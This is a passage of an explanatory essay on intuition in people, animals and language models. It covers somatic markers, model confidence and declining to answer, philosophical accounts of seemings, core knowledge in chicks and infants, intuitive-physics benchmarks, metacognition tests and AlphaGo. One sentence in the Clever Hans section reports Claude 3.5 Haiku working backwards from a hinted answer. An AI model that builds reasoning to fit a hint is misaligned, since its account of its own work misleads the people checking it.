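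These patterns are short-lived, which may explain why it is hard to put a model in a mood. People in a happy mood rely more on gut feeling and make faster gains early in the Iowa game, while people in a sad mood improve more slowly and deliberately. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this with small open models in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* Before the game, each model imagined a scene that would arouse a given emotion, without naming the emotion. On average, this didn't significantly change its play. In some set-ups, though, anger made models less sensitive to penalties and quicker to settle on a few decks.

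Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, built an artificial marker instead. He recorded the emotional part of a small model's internal activity as it read about an experience, then added that activity back in as an "echo" when a similar situation came up later. In one test, the model read about being robbed, bitten by a dog and falling through a rotten floor in an abandoned warehouse district, and then continued a story set on a quiet street after sunset. Another company's model rated how threatening each continuation was, from 1 to 10, without being given information about how Glover had produced it. The average rating was 3.45 with no memory, 4.88 with the echo alone, 6.60 with a written summary of the bad experiences and 7.33 with both.

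The echo improved the model's decisions only when combined with the written summary. The model made good choices 80 percent of the time with both and 52 percent with the summary alone, while the echo alone made no significant difference. Glover compares the model that had only the summary to Damasio's patients, who know but don't feel. That comparison assumes Damasio's explanation of the patients, which is disputed. The experiment still shows that an emotional signal can turn knowledge into better choices in a small neural network. The signal had to come from outside, because nothing suggests that the model stores such echoes itself.

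Language models have no bodies, but Damasio's theory allows for hunches without a bodily reaction. Once the brain has learned to link a situation with a bodily reaction, it can simulate the reaction through an "as-if" loop, and according to *Unconscious knowledge*, it does so more often than not. Critics of the theory give the body even less importance. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes Damasio's hypothesis as a weakened version of a nineteenth-century theory that traced emotional feelings to bodily reactions, and calls the evidence against that older theory overwhelming. If the critics are right, a model's lack of a body is little evidence that it couldn't have hunches. On Damasio's view, though, the simulation is a shortcut for reactions the body has already had, and a language model has had none.

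### The feeling of rightness

Most intuitive answers come without effort. Someone who says that half of $100 is $50 feels no need to check. The psychologist Valerie Thompson calls this the feeling of rightness. In her experiments, people gave the first answer that came to mind, rated how right it felt, and then took as long as they liked to reconsider. The weaker the feeling, the longer they thought and the more often they changed their answer. A weak feeling of rightness is one answer to De Neys's question of what prompts a person to start deliberating.

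The feeling is an imperfect guide because it depends heavily on how easily the answer came to mind, and wrong answers can come easily too, as "ten cents" does in the bat-and-ball problem.

The nearest equivalent in a model is confidence. Researchers can measure it by reading off the probability the model gives to its answer or by asking the model how sure it is. Either measure is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the answers given with 70 percent confidence are right. It discriminates well if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gave 60 percent confidence to every answer and was right 60 percent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would never indicate which answers to check.

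Some researchers think this confidence doesn't show whether a model is right. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, divide human judgement into seven stages, one of which is monitoring one's own errors. They argue that in language models "forced confidence and hallucination" replace this stage. On their account, a model produces true and false sentences by the same process, and nothing inside it distinguishes them.

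Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use any confidence signal of their own. They gave models 1,000 hard factual questions with four possible answers, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The models answered each question once and could not decline. The researchers recorded the probability of each chosen answer and used 1,000 other questions to rescale these probabilities to match how often the model was right. They also asked each model to review its answer and rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

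Then the models got the same questions with a fifth option, to give no answer. Tests of uncertainty in animals work in a similar way. The researchers described the result with a simple formula:

Pr(decline) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the β values come from fitting the formula to a model's choices. If confidence affects the choice, β₁ is clearly negative, because a more confident model declines less often. The formula also gives the level of confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or decline. In all four models the researchers analysed, confidence from the first round predicted which questions the model would decline in the second. Its effect was about ten times as large as that of other factors, such as the question's topic.

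To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the internal activity of one model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. They measured how its activity differed between questions it had answered with high confidence and with low confidence, using only questions it got right so that the difference would reflect confidence and not accuracy. Adding this difference to the model's activity made it decline to answer less often, and subtracting it made it decline more often. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers chose the questions by how far the model's confidence in its answer exceeded its confidence in declining. The difference may therefore partly reflect how inclined the model was to decline.

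The first finding doesn't have this problem, because the researchers measured confidence before the models could decline. The finding counts against the claim that models have nothing like error monitoring, though not every model behaved this way. A fifth model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, declined only 4 percent of the questions, and the researchers left it out.

Another finding by Kumaran and colleagues resembles Thompson's. The models' stated confidence was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, yet it helped to predict when models would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. So a model's behaviour, like a person's, follows a sense of confidence that is not the best available guide to whether an answer is right. The model's internal activity just before the answer held more information about confidence than either measure.

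Li and colleagues tested how people and models act on known odds. Players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet on the colour of the box that hid a coin. People bet little when the split was six to four and much more when it was nine to one. Most models changed their bets far less. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90 percent at every split and scored highest, because the larger group is always the better bet. People adjusted each bet to how safe it felt, which lowered their scores.

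People also use the feeling of rightness to decide when to stop thinking. Reasoning models often seem not to stop when they should. *MetaCtrl* (2026) presents examples in which a model reached the key step of a solution and then went on checking it or trying other ideas, sometimes until it arrived at a wrong answer. Its method adds a separate controller that monitors the chain of thought and ends it when the solution looks sufficient. The examples illustrate this method, so they don't show how common the problem is. But if models reliably used their confidence to decide when to stop, such a controller would add little.

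Whether any of this is a feeling depends on what a feeling is. A number that tracks accuracy isn't enough, since a weather service's 70 percent chance of rain can be well calibrated and nobody thinks the service feels sure. The confidence of Kumaran's models also affects what they do next, which is part of the role Thompson gave to the feeling of rightness. The other part, making a person reconsider, remains largely untested in models, since declining to answer is not the same as reconsidering. These experiments give no evidence about whether there is something it is like for a model to be unsure, but that doesn't matter for predicting which answers need checking.

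Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a human who has senses, other people and institutions to correct mistakes with a model reduced to its text generator. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) objects that much of the difference they find is therefore built into their premises. The warning about users from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is easier to accept, and it fits Thompson's results. A fluent answer can give the reader a "feeling of knowing", which comes partly from ease. The reader may then skip the check that a hesitant answer would have prompted, whether or not the model had doubts.

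### Seemings and the argument from consciousness

Philosophers usually mean something else by "intuition", as a thought experiment can show. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but most philosophers who hear the story immediately think that he doesn't know it. Edmund Gettier published the case in 1963, and it persuaded many of them that knowledge is more than justified true belief.

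They call that immediate verdict an intuition. George Bealer described it as a seeming, a state in which something strikes a person as true, and argued that it differs from belief. One of his examples is the principle that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it. Logicians know this leads to a contradiction, and Bealer didn't believe it, but it still seemed true to him. For Elijah Chudnoff, an intuition also involves seeming to see what makes the claim true. If you picture a shape with a dent in it and push the dent outwards, you can see that the shape gains area while its outline gets shorter.

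The philosopher John Bengson, in *Intuition in Philosophical Inquiry*, prefers the word "presentation". A hope has content but doesn't represent the world as being that way, while a belief does. On his view, an intuition also *presents* the world as being that way, much as seeing a red cup presents the cup as red. Such a state is conscious and arises spontaneously, not as a conclusion from other thoughts. It can be vivid or hazy, it can be wrong, and it inclines the person to believe what it presents.

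The main alternative to Bengson's view is that people infer their verdicts from what they already believe. He finds this hard to reconcile with several observations. The verdicts come without conscious steps and sometimes contradict what the person believed before. People are also often very confident in them without being able to cite independent reasons that would justify so much confidence.

This account supplies an argument that models have no intuitions:

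1. An intuition is a conscious state that presents something as true.
2. Language models have no conscious states.
3. So language models have no intuitions, and their answers don't express any.

Many people would hesitate over the second premise and accept only that nobody can establish whether models have conscious states. That weaker premise shows only that nobody can establish whether models have intuitions, not that they have none.

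Whether models have intuitions in Bengson's sense depends on whether they are conscious, because they could satisfy most of the other items on his list. Their quick answers can be wrong, come without written steps and vary in strength, if probability counts as strength. Models also show something like a seeming that persists despite better knowledge. In the car-wash experiments, the short distance biased them towards "walk" although they have learned that a car wash needs a car. A spelling checker's suggestions could meet some of these conditions too, which is why Bengson needs consciousness on the list.

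Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson reject the first premise. Sosa thinks an intuition is an attraction to accept a claim, which comes from understanding the claim. He denies that anything stands between the fact and the judgement the way visual experience stands between a cup and the belief that it is there. Williamson thinks there is no special state, only judgements and inclinations to judge, which people reach with their everyday abilities. When he considers a case like Smith's, he notices an inclination to believe the verdict and no further seeming.

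Accounts like these don't need the premise about consciousness, so the question is whether models have beliefs or inclinations to believe. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say they do not, because models learn how language behaves and form no beliefs about the world. The experiment that edited a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower suggests otherwise, since the edit also changed other things the model wrote about the tower. Beliefs are connected in much this way, but a philosopher who thinks that believing something requires caring whether it is true could still deny that models have beliefs.

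The philosopher Herman Cappelen doubts that philosophers rely on intuitions at all. He examined well-known thought experiments and found that philosophers usually argue for their verdicts. He thinks "intuitively" in their papers is often only a hedge, or a sign that a claim is common ground. If he is right, the argument from consciousness matters little to philosophy. A model's verdict on Smith could be judged by the reasons given for it, which a reader can assess without knowing anything about the model's inner life.

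Whether a model must be conscious to have intuitions therefore depends on the account of intuition. If models have no conscious states, they have no intuitions in Bealer's, Chudnoff's or Bengson's sense, however good their answers are. They could still have intuitions in Sosa's or Williamson's sense. They could also have something that works like a hunch, since Damasio allowed for markers that never reach consciousness, and confidence that serves some of the same functions as the feeling of rightness.

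Even if some models are conscious, they may not have seemings. A model might be conscious of something and still produce its verdict on Smith without anything striking it as true. Asking the model would not settle the matter, because its training text is full of people saying that something just seems right, and models often describe their own workings as people would.

If nobody can find out, then on the presentation accounts nobody can say whether a model's answer expresses an intuition. Supporters of these accounts rarely emphasise that the same problem can arise with people. On these accounts, someone who gives the standard verdict on Smith because a lecturer taught it has no intuition about the case, and a listener may be unable to tell.

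### Artificial intuitions

Philosophers have nevertheless started to collect models' verdicts. Experimental philosophy uses empirical methods (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen, *Experimental Philosophy*) and often studies intuitions by asking ordinary people for their judgements. Free will is one of its standard topics. In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Knobe (2025) describes a universe in which everything is completely caused by what happened before. When Mia has a bagel for breakfast there, a chain of causes leads back to the beginning of the universe. People then say whether anyone in that universe can be morally responsible for anything.

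Models could stand in for the people in such surveys if their answers predict what people would say. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* is about a bolder "non-predictive" use, in which a model's verdicts count as evidence even where they differ from people's. The paper notes that people's answers change with the order of the questions, and that many people misunderstand determinism, for example by taking it to mean that their decisions make no difference to what happens. It argues that a model without such faults could in principle be a better judge than the people surveyed.

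The researchers then tested models on free will and determinism. The models understood the deterministic scenarios better than human participants had, but irrelevant factors, including how questions were framed and ordered, still strongly affected their answers. The researchers conclude that models need substantial technical improvements before they can be a source of stable and unbiased intuitions.

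Their argument doesn't depend on whether the models feel anything. They treat a verdict like an instrument reading, so what matters is whether the instrument is reliable. This is a sensible way to avoid the problem of consciousness, but reliability is hard to establish here. Kahneman and Klein trust quick judgement only where clear feedback has trained it, and there are no established answers about free will to provide that feedback. A model whose answers no longer depended on question order would be consistent but could still be wrong. Models learned about Gettier's story largely from texts by philosophers who had already reached a verdict, so their agreement with those philosophers adds little evidence.

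Bengson's conditions for trusting an intuition offer another way to judge models, and several have nothing to do with how the verdict feels. The person should have mastered the relevant concepts, know the relevant facts, notice ambiguities and resist bias. Going by the free-will tests, models do well on concepts and poorly on bias. Bengson also asks for acquaintance with qualities such as colours and felt pain, and for the intention to find the truth. On most views, a model that has only read about pain isn't acquainted with it, which matters more for a question about cruelty than for one about sets. Chiodo (2026) argues similarly in *What AI philosophers lack* that philosophy by AI can't replace human philosophy, because human authors can draw on their own lives to make sense of things.

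Inarimori, in *Philosophical Intuitions in the Free Will Debate*, holds that models' intuitions could be worth more than people's if models were free of bias and misunderstanding, but he doesn't rely on them to settle the free-will debate. The debate arose because philosophers' intuitions conflict, so in his view philosophers can't settle it by consulting themselves. He would use the intuitions of ordinary people, corrected for their misunderstandings of determinism, together with research into the psychological processes that produce them. On that approach a model can't replace survey respondents, though one that understands determinism well might help identify the respondents who misunderstood it.

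## What animals and infants expect before they are taught

The nurse's worry about a patient comes from years on the ward, and a language model's quick answers come from trillions of tokens of text. Newly hatched chicks avoid a drop without any such preparation. In experiments published in 1960 by the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk, chicks less than a day old stood on a board across a sheet of glass. A surface lay just under the glass on one side of the board, and there was a drop on the other. The chicks always hopped off on the shallow side.

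This is intuition in the sense of inborn expectation. Deciding whether a model could have anything similar requires knowing what animals inherit and which moment in a model's history corresponds to birth.

### Instinct and core knowledge

An instinct, strictly speaking, is an inherited pattern of behaviour. A greylag goose that sees an egg outside its nest reaches over it and rolls it back with its bill. In the 1930s Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen found that if someone takes the egg away halfway, the goose often keeps drawing its empty bill back to the nest. The goose has inherited a movement and a trigger, and this behaviour doesn't require any expectation about eggs.

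The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others think that people and many animals also inherit expectations about objects, space, number and other agents, which they call core knowledge. These expectations can influence many kinds of behaviour, including where an animal looks, reaches and searches. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of a basic grasp of objects in infants, apes, marine mammals, crows and chicks.

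Core knowledge can look just like learned intuition, since both give quick answers that the individual can't explain. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know what the individual has already experienced. That is hard with babies and much easier with chicks, because an experimenter can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches.

### A drawbridge and five balls

In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-old infants a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters put a box behind the screen. In one event the screen rose, hid the box and stopped where it would have hit the box. In the other it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event, even though they had already lost interest in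 that movement. Baillargeon and her colleagues concluded that the infants expected the hidden box to still be there and to block the screen.

Looking time is indirect evidence, since infants might look longer at the larger movement because they enjoy it. Baillargeon tested this in 1987 by showing other infants the same two movements with no box, and they looked about equally long at both. With the box, some infants of three and a half months also looked longer at the impossible movement.

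Even so, an infant of five months has been awake for well over a thousand hours, which is plenty of time to learn that boxes block screens. In a 2009 study, Rosa Rugani, Giorgio Vallortigara and their colleagues reduced that time to a few days by testing newly hatched chicks. They raised each chick with five identical objects, because chicks treat the things they grow up with as companions and try to stay near them. On the third or fourth day, each chick watched three of the objects disappear behind one screen and two behind another. When free to move, the chicks went to the screen that hid three. They did the same when the researchers matched the sets for total surface area or outline, so they weren't just following the larger amount of material.

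In a harder version, the experimenters then moved some of the objects from one screen to the other, one at a time and in full view. If four objects start behind the left screen and one behind the right, and two then move from left to right, the right screen ends up hiding three objects and the left two. The chicks chose the screen that hid more objects at the end, whichever way the first or last object had moved.

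These chicks had learned which objects to stay near, but they are much less likely to have learned in three days to keep a running count of hidden objects. So chicks seem to hatch with something close to core knowledge of number, or with an extremely fast way of learning it.

### Evolution and pretraining

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) points out that a newborn zebra can run across the savannah after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It would get nowhere if it started by twitching its muscles at random and keeping whatever worked. Karpathy thinks that much of what people call learning in animals is really the brain maturing, and that evolution has already given the brain a powerful starting point. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because developers can't rerun evolution, but they can give a network a starting point by training it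 to predict documents from the internet.

Evolution favours traits that help animals leave surviving descendants, so an expectation about hidden objects spreads if it helps an animal eat, escape or breed. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of the next token, so it favours any knowledge that improves prediction, from irregular verbs to the plot of *Hamlet*. Evolution also provides much less feedback. An animal's whole life yields one result, the number of its surviving offspring, and new variants arise at random, whereas backpropagation repeatedly adjusts every weight to reduce the model's error.

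Evolution has shaped animals for hundreds of millions of years, but it can pass on very little information through the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes, while an adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. The genome can't specify every connection, so each brain has to grow and learn. Developers, by contrast, can copy all of a trained model's weights. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that one version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens it trained on. That is about 130 gigabytes, well over a hundred times the size of the genome.

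Patel, who was interviewing Karpathy, raised this difference in size as an objection. He argued that evolution gives an animal only a way of finding knowledge, whereas pretraining gives the model the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, but said that the network also develops general methods during pretraining, such as the ability to pick up a new pattern from examples in the text it is given. He suspects that the factual knowledge holds models back, and would like to remove much of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

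The chicks partly support each side. A chick doesn't hatch knowing which objects to follow, and learns this from whatever it sees first, so in this case Patel is right that evolution supplies a way of learning. But a chick less than a day old already avoids a drop, which is knowledge in any ordinary sense. Evolution seems to pass on whatever has stayed true for millions of generations, such as that falling is dangerous, and leave the rest to learning. Pretraining doesn't select in this way, so a model starts out with reliable facts, recent gossip and the common mistakes of the people who wrote its training text.

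Whether a model's expectations are inborn therefore depends on what counts as its birth. When a user first meets a model, it already has expectations about almost everything, and from the user's point of view they are all inborn. But if birth is the moment before training, when the weights are random, a model has hardly any. Garrido and colleagues tested 20 untrained copies of a video network on picking the impossible scene out of a pair. On three properties of objects, the copies scored between 51 and 52 percent, where guessing gives 50. Engineers do build some structure into a network, but nothing like the chick's fear of a drop.

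This is part of what Karpathy means when he writes that developers are "summoning ghosts" rather than building animals. By ghosts he means imperfect replicas of people, made from people's writing. He thinks later training might make models more like animals, but they might equally stay as different from animals as planes are from birds.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, also traces models' abilities back to people. Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, tells three stories about intelligence, featuring a golem, stone soup and a digital child. The golem is a clay figure that comes to life and, in many versions, runs out of control. According to the Templeton Foundation, Gopnik thinks this is the wrong story for current systems. In the stone soup tale, travellers promise a village soup made from only a stone, then persuade the villagers to add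 carrots, onions and meat. In Gopnik's version, technology companies promise intelligence from a simple algorithm, and the public supplies the text, pictures and ratings that make it good.

Gopnik has long argued that children push, drop and combine things to find out what causes what, and so discover facts that nobody has told them. On this view, a language model is more like a library than a child. The comparison describes pretraining well but is less convincing for the later training that rewards correct answers, though people still set most of the problems.

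### Everyday expectations in stories and pictures

A model has no inborn expectations, so it has to learn from its training data that glass breaks and that people hide their disappointment. *INTUIT*, by Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues, tests this kind of knowledge with short stories. In one, somebody either sets down a glass ornament gently or drops it, and the reader chooses among four outcomes. Changing a few words changes the right answer, so knowing that glass is fragile isn't enough. Other stories also require a second inference, such as whether the owner will be upset. The researchers wrote 24 templates, from which software generated 5,760 versions, so that the questions couldn't have appeared in the models' training data.

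The study compared 147 people with GPT-4o, two smaller GPT models and o3-mini. On stories with one inference, people got about 86 percent right in the basic version. GPT-4o was about three points behind people when it had to make the inference, and the smaller models were further behind. All four models fell furthest behind people on questions about what objects are for and what people intend, and did better relative to people on questions about feelings. One would expect this of systems that learned from writing, because authors describe feelings at length and seldom explain what everyday objects such as saucepans are for. When the stories required two inferences, people's scores fell, and GPT-4o did about as well as they did.

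Those models are old now, and newer ones have caught up with people on tests that use only text. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7 percent, and Claude Fable, an Anthropic model from 2026, reached 81.9 percent. Its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 86.6 percent, according to the website Tabbit. Nine people are a small sample, so the scores show only that the best models and ordinary people are now roughly level on this test.

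To test whether someone understands false beliefs, psychologists use stories in which a person has missed a change that the reader knows about. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 passed the standard version but sometimes failed when researchers reworded it. In one variation by Tomer Ullman, a bag has the wrong label but is transparent, so anyone can see what is inside. Earlier models answered as if the person would believe the label. The book attributes this to the models having learned only from language, without ever seeing a transparent bag.

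The gap is much larger when the test uses pictures. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues collected 522 questions about images and short videos that any attentive adult should be able to answer, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why someone stops running after a bus. Twenty people got 93.1 percent right. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6 percent, even with its longest reasoning. Most models scored lowest on questions about people's intentions, roles and relationships.

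Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if every reviewer agreed on the answer, and discarded about 85 percent of their drafts, which favours people. When they sorted the models' mistakes by cause, about 53 percent came from misreading what was visible, such as missing a decisive detail or mistaking one person for another, and 41 percent from failing to infer what wasn't shown. A model that can explain why people stop running after buses will still fail if it misses that the bus has pulled away. The score is therefore weaker evidence about the models' expectations than it appears, though a home robot would also need to apply its expectations to what it sees.

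### Surprise at impossible scenes

The drawbridge experiment needs no words, so researchers can give a version of it to networks that have never processed any. Garrido and colleagues used V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by predicting the hidden parts of videos. It predicts an internal summary of those parts rather than their pixels. The researchers measured its "surprise" as the distance between what it predicted and what came next. In one pair of clips, a ball rolls behind a screen, and in the impossible clip it never comes out.

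V-JEPA's predictions were further off for the impossible clip in 98 percent of pairs on a test called IntPhys, but in only 66 and 62 percent on two others. A version trained on about a week of video still did better than chance. Language models that accept video, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, performed close to chance when asked which clip was impossible. Garrido and colleagues take V-JEPA's results as a challenge to the idea that core knowledge has to be inborn. The work shows that a moderate amount of video can be enough to learn such expectations, so the infants in the drawbridge study could also have learned theirs. It doesn't show that they did, and it has little bearing on what a day-old chick expects.

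The success did not carry over to harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses more realistic scenes, with moving cameras, shadows and cluttered backgrounds. Its clips come in sets of four, so that an ending that is possible in one clip is impossible in another. For example, a ball can keep rolling straight along an empty path but not through a brick. A network therefore can't succeed by reacting to how a clip looks. People were right 96 percent of the time. The kind of V-JEPA that had scored 98 percent on the old test scored 54 percent, and the newer V-JEPA 2 scored 58 percent.

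One possible reason is that internet videos differ from what babies see, such as spoons falling off their own tables. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from cameras that three small children wore on their heads. It scored 50 percent on IntPhys 2, while a network trained on more than 1.7 million hours of other video scored 52. The researchers suspect that a child learns physics partly by moving and seeing what changes, which is close to Dreyfus's view of the body. They concede that 472 hours is far less than a child sees.

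A network may also be surprised for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each impossible event became visible and measured surprise only there. They used 150 pairs of clips to test a network partway through its training on video from infants' head cameras. The usual method, which averages surprise over the whole picture, counted 66 pairs as correct. In 19 of those, surprise was no higher where the impossible event happened. In another 24 pairs, surprise was higher there, but the average didn't show this. Developmental psychologists have the same difficulty, since an infant's total looking time may not show where the infant was looking.

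The most recent test adds sound. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) ask a model to match a sound with the video of the event that made it, or the reverse, so that neither sight nor sound alone is enough. On the basic tasks, the network they built for the purpose averaged 65.5 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a language model trained on text, images and sound, averaged 65.3 percent, while people scored between 84 and 99 percent depending on the task.

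### Declining a hard question

Researchers can also test without words whether an animal knows when it is unsure. In a 1995 study by J. David Smith and colleagues, a dolphin heard a tone and pressed one paddle if it was exactly 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower. A third paddle let it skip the trial. The dolphin skipped mostly when the tone was just below 2,100 hertz, where it also made the most mistakes and tended to hesitate and waver on the way to the paddles.

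The dolphin need not have felt unsure. Tones near the boundary had often led to no reward, so it may simply have learned to avoid them. Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment with two rhesus monkeys is harder to explain this way. Each monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, could either take a memory test on it or decline. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned a less attractive pellet. The monkeys had to choose before they saw the test, so they could not judge its difficulty from the screen. They declined more often after long delays, and they were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they could not decline. The simplest explanation is that they could tell whether they remembered the picture.

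In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted the method to models released between early 2024 and August 2025. A model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate whose record on earlier questions it has seen, with the aim of maximising the team's score. A model that can use its own confidence should hand over the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman identified these questions by testing each model beforehand.

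The sceptic's explanation applies here too, because a long question about an obscure topic looks hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, length and, where possible, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still passed more often on questions they had got wrong, but the correlation was weak, at most 0.3. Models often relied on outward signs of difficulty instead, sometimes wrongly. For example, several passed on questions with numerical answers, although they did better on those than on average. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone. Newer models tended to do better, which fits the stronger effect that Kumaran and colleagues found when models could decline to answer.

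In a second game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that can predict what it would have said can avoid repeating it. Because answers sometimes change anyway, he also ran a version in which he said only that the earlier answer had been lost. Some models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best only half as often as they should have.

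Wordless tests suit animals because animals can't describe their doubts. They also suit language models, because a model can produce fluent descriptions of doubt whether or not it has any. Ackerman's games still present the questions as text, but they measure what the model does when mistakes are penalized instead of relying on its descriptions of itself. This also makes it possible to compare a model with a dolphin, which can't answer a questionnaire.

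### From Clever Hans to the gibbons

Psychologists learned to be this careful through two opposite mistakes, which the magazine Asterisk recounts as a lesson for AI. In 1882 George Romanes, a friend of Darwin's, published a book describing scorpions that attempted suicide and foxes that took revenge after a failed hunt. Later, a horse called Clever Hans drew crowds by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof, and his owner sincerely believed he could do arithmetic. An investigation found that the horse was reading the questioner's face and posture, which unintentionally showed him when to stop.

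Behaviourism was a reaction against such stories. John Watson declared in 1913 that psychology should stop referring to consciousness, and B. F. Skinner studied rats that pressed levers for food, expecting to find the same principles in nearly everything animals and people do. His experiments were rigorous, but they gave the rats little chance to do anything else. When Jane Goodall reported in 1960 that chimpanzees used sticks to fish for termites, many scientists dismissed her as sentimental.

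Some animals failed tests because the tests did not suit their bodies. Gibbons ignored tools that lay on the ground, and researchers concluded that they could not use tools. But gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poor at picking things up from a flat surface. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them. Elephants failed to recognise themselves in mirrors that were too small for them.

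Both mistakes are easy to make with language models. Like Clever Hans, a model is good at picking up what its user expects, so a user who treats it as conscious may get replies that sound conscious. A tester who hints at the right answer may get it only because of the hint, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from one. People also underestimated GPT-3, as they had the gibbons, because of how they tested it. When they asked only for immediate answers, it often failed word problems that it could solve once someone added "Let's think step by step".

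Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner's book on language helped to end behaviourism's dominance, and it called for research instead of claims based on a small part of the evidence. But in 2023 he argued in the New York Times that a program like ChatGPT might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. When readers typed the sentence into ChatGPT, it correctly interpreted it as meaning that nobody can reason with John.

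## Intuition as a guide to where to look: Go and mathematics

De Groot's chess masters used recognition to pick out the moves worth considering before they calculated anything. Intuition in this sense is a judgement about which approach is worth trying, made before trying it. It doesn't have to supply the answer. A geologist with excellent intuition about where to drill can still find oil in only one hole out of three.

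The French mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that discovery consists in not making useless combinations, and that the useless ones hardly ever enter an inventor's mind. In the board game Go, a player has about 250 legal moves each turn, so there are 250¹⁰, or roughly a million billion billion, ways to play the next ten moves. No computer can examine them all, so anything that plays Go well must likewise ignore nearly all of them.

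### Turing's two faculties

In his 1938 doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity. He described intuition as making spontaneous judgements that don't result from conscious reasoning, such as seeing that a step is valid. Ingenuity is arranging propositions, and perhaps drawings, so that a mathematician can accept each step by intuition.

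Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable. Someone must therefore judge whether further rules are sound, and no fixed list can replace all such judgements. According to *Godel and Turing on Mathematical Intuition* (Beccuti, 2024), Gödel and Turing both concluded that formal methods need intuition. Turing thought that ingenuity, however, was dispensable in principle. Once the rules are fixed, a machine can list every proof they allow until it reaches the right one, so that "ingenuity is replaced by patience".

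A mathematician who senses where to look does not need this patience, so in Turing's terms that sense belongs more to ingenuity than to intuition. In a letter of about 1940, which Copeland reproduces in *The Mathematical Objection*, Turing wondered whether his friend Max Newman's word "inspiration" would be better than "intuition", but kept his own. In a footnote to his thesis, he also sets aside what he calls a most important faculty, the one that distinguishes interesting topics from others.

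### AlphaGo

For decades, people said Go programs were weak because the game depended on intuition. In January 2016 DeepMind announced AlphaGo, a program that separated quick judgement from search so cleanly that researchers could run one without the other.

Silver, Huang and colleagues described it that year in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. A "policy network" looked at a position and gave every legal move a probability. It had learned from 30 million positions in games between strong players, and it predicted the player's actual move 57 percent of the time. A "value network" looked at a position and estimated who would win. The search then played out possible continuations, and at each position it followed the move with the highest value of

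Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, Q is the average result of those tries, and c is a constant. At first, the search follows the policy network's suggestions. As N grows, the second term shrinks and the choice depends more on Q.

A version of the policy network that had also practised against itself used no search, yet it won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, one of the best older programs, which simulated 100,000 continuations per move. But the weaker network, trained only on human games, was better at guiding the search. The researchers suggested this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on a single best one.

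The successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and combined the two networks into one. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in 2017 that it reached a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four, so the version without search would practically never beat the full program. Yet the version without search was almost as strong as the first AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and used search when it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0.

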